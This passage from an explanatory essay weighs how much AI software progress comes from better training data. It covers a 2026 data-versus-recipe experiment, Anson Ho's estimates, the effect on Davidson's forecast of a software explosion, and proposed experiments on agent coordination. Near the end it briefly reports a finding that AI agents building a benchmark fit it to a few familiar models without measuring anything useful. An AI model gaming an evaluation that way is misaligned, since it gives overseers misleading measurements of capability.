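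*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an article on Dwarkesh Patel's site, describes a small version of that experiment. The experiment combined a typical public model recipe and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger part of the web and uses a trained classifier to find useful pages.

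The models were scored on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer model recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

According to the article, the two gains are mostly independent, since the sum of one effect for each dataset and one for each recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the combined saving was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while fully independent savings would have multiplied to about 44-fold. Data's share of the combined gain depends on how one divides this overlap. On a logarithmic scale, the share is about 92% if data gets credit for its full 12-fold saving and about 52% if the model recipe gets full credit first, so data supplied at least half of the gain in this experiment.

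The experiment may exaggerate the value of better data for the largest models. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad pages, while a large one can learn from a bigger and messier collection. Filtering also leaves fewer pages, so a large model has to train on the same ones more often. Many improvements to model design were useful mainly because they let developers train larger models without failures, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

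The experiment also left out synthetic data and expert work, the kinds of data that Millidge considered most important. Most of the datasets came from the same web archive, and developers can improve a dataset only so much by choosing better pages from a fixed archive.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI also suspects that most software progress comes from data. His best guess is that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, it would have fallen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain this.

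Synthetic data could account for part of the reduction in construction time. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. Learning from a larger model is less useful at the frontier, because somebody has to train the larger model first.

Ho's other explanation is that some inventions help more as developers use more computing power. In one study, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design for language models, grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress might then come from using a few old inventions at a larger scale. But the study extrapolated this trend to 10²³ operations from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸.

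### How the answer changes Davidson's forecast

These explanations matter because Davidson's forecast of a software explosion extends the past trend. In his Forethought essay, he accepts that much of that trend may come from better data, and that forecasts, including his own, are too aggressive if data becomes much harder to improve once the explosion starts.

The effect on the forecast depends on *r*, the return on research effort, which must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. Forethought estimates *r* by comparing past software progress with the growth of research effort. If two-thirds of that progress came from better data, and the same growth in effort improves data only half as much above the human-quality ceiling, *r* would fall by a third. An estimate of 2 would fall to about 1.3, so progress would still accelerate, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.8, which is too low for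 acceleration.

Davidson expects a milder effect, a constant handicap that would leave *r* unchanged. Programming and mathematics are the best fields for testing this, because models already train on problems in them that few people can solve.

Davidson says that if software progress would have been half as fast without growing training budgets, *r* would be half as large, which could plausibly block the explosion. He counts this as a shortage of computing power. Ho points out that data might offer a way around it, because better training environments could improve a model without a larger training run. A large role for data therefore makes the explosion less likely if good data runs out, but more likely if progress would otherwise have depended on larger training runs.

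It also matters which kind of data improved. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted in response to the experiment on Patel's site that automated researchers could test many of these improvements by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. A training run of 10¹⁹ operations would take about seven hours on one chip at 400 trillion operations a second. Automated researchers could try thousands of ways of filtering web pages with runs like this, although they would still need larger runs to confirm the best ones. But they can't use such runs to find out who will repay a new loan.

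Ho now considers a software explosion less likely than he did before looking into the evidence, though he doesn't rule it out. He also thinks some estimates of *r* are too low because they assume software improves threefold a year rather than tenfold.

### Experiments that would measure the speed-up

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests repeating its experiment with larger models and measuring how much new high-quality data improves a model, both in pretraining and in later training. It also proposes comparing what laboratories spend on data with what they spend on chips and researchers. Ho would also like to see how much software progress slows when researchers have less computing power, which would show how much damage the competition for chips could do.

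Trammell proposes testing coordination by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and the same amount of time. Researchers could then see when extra agents begin to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools let larger groups work well. Fixing the time matters because longer projects also slow down as the easy improvements run out.

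The same design would work for data construction if the agents built a benchmark instead. The judges would need models the agents had never tested, because Zhu and colleagues found that agents can fit a benchmark closely to a few familiar models without measuring anything useful.

Researchers could measure *f* and *s* in a randomised trial by assigning similar datasets to teams with and without AI agents and recording how long each stage took. They would set the quality standard in advance and time each project until its dataset met that standard, including any failed rounds. If completion times for similar projects typically differ by a factor of about 1.6, ten projects in each group would be enough to detect a halving of the average time. But the trial would measure only the agents available at the time, and it would take most of a year if the benchmarks took forty weeks to build without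 AI.
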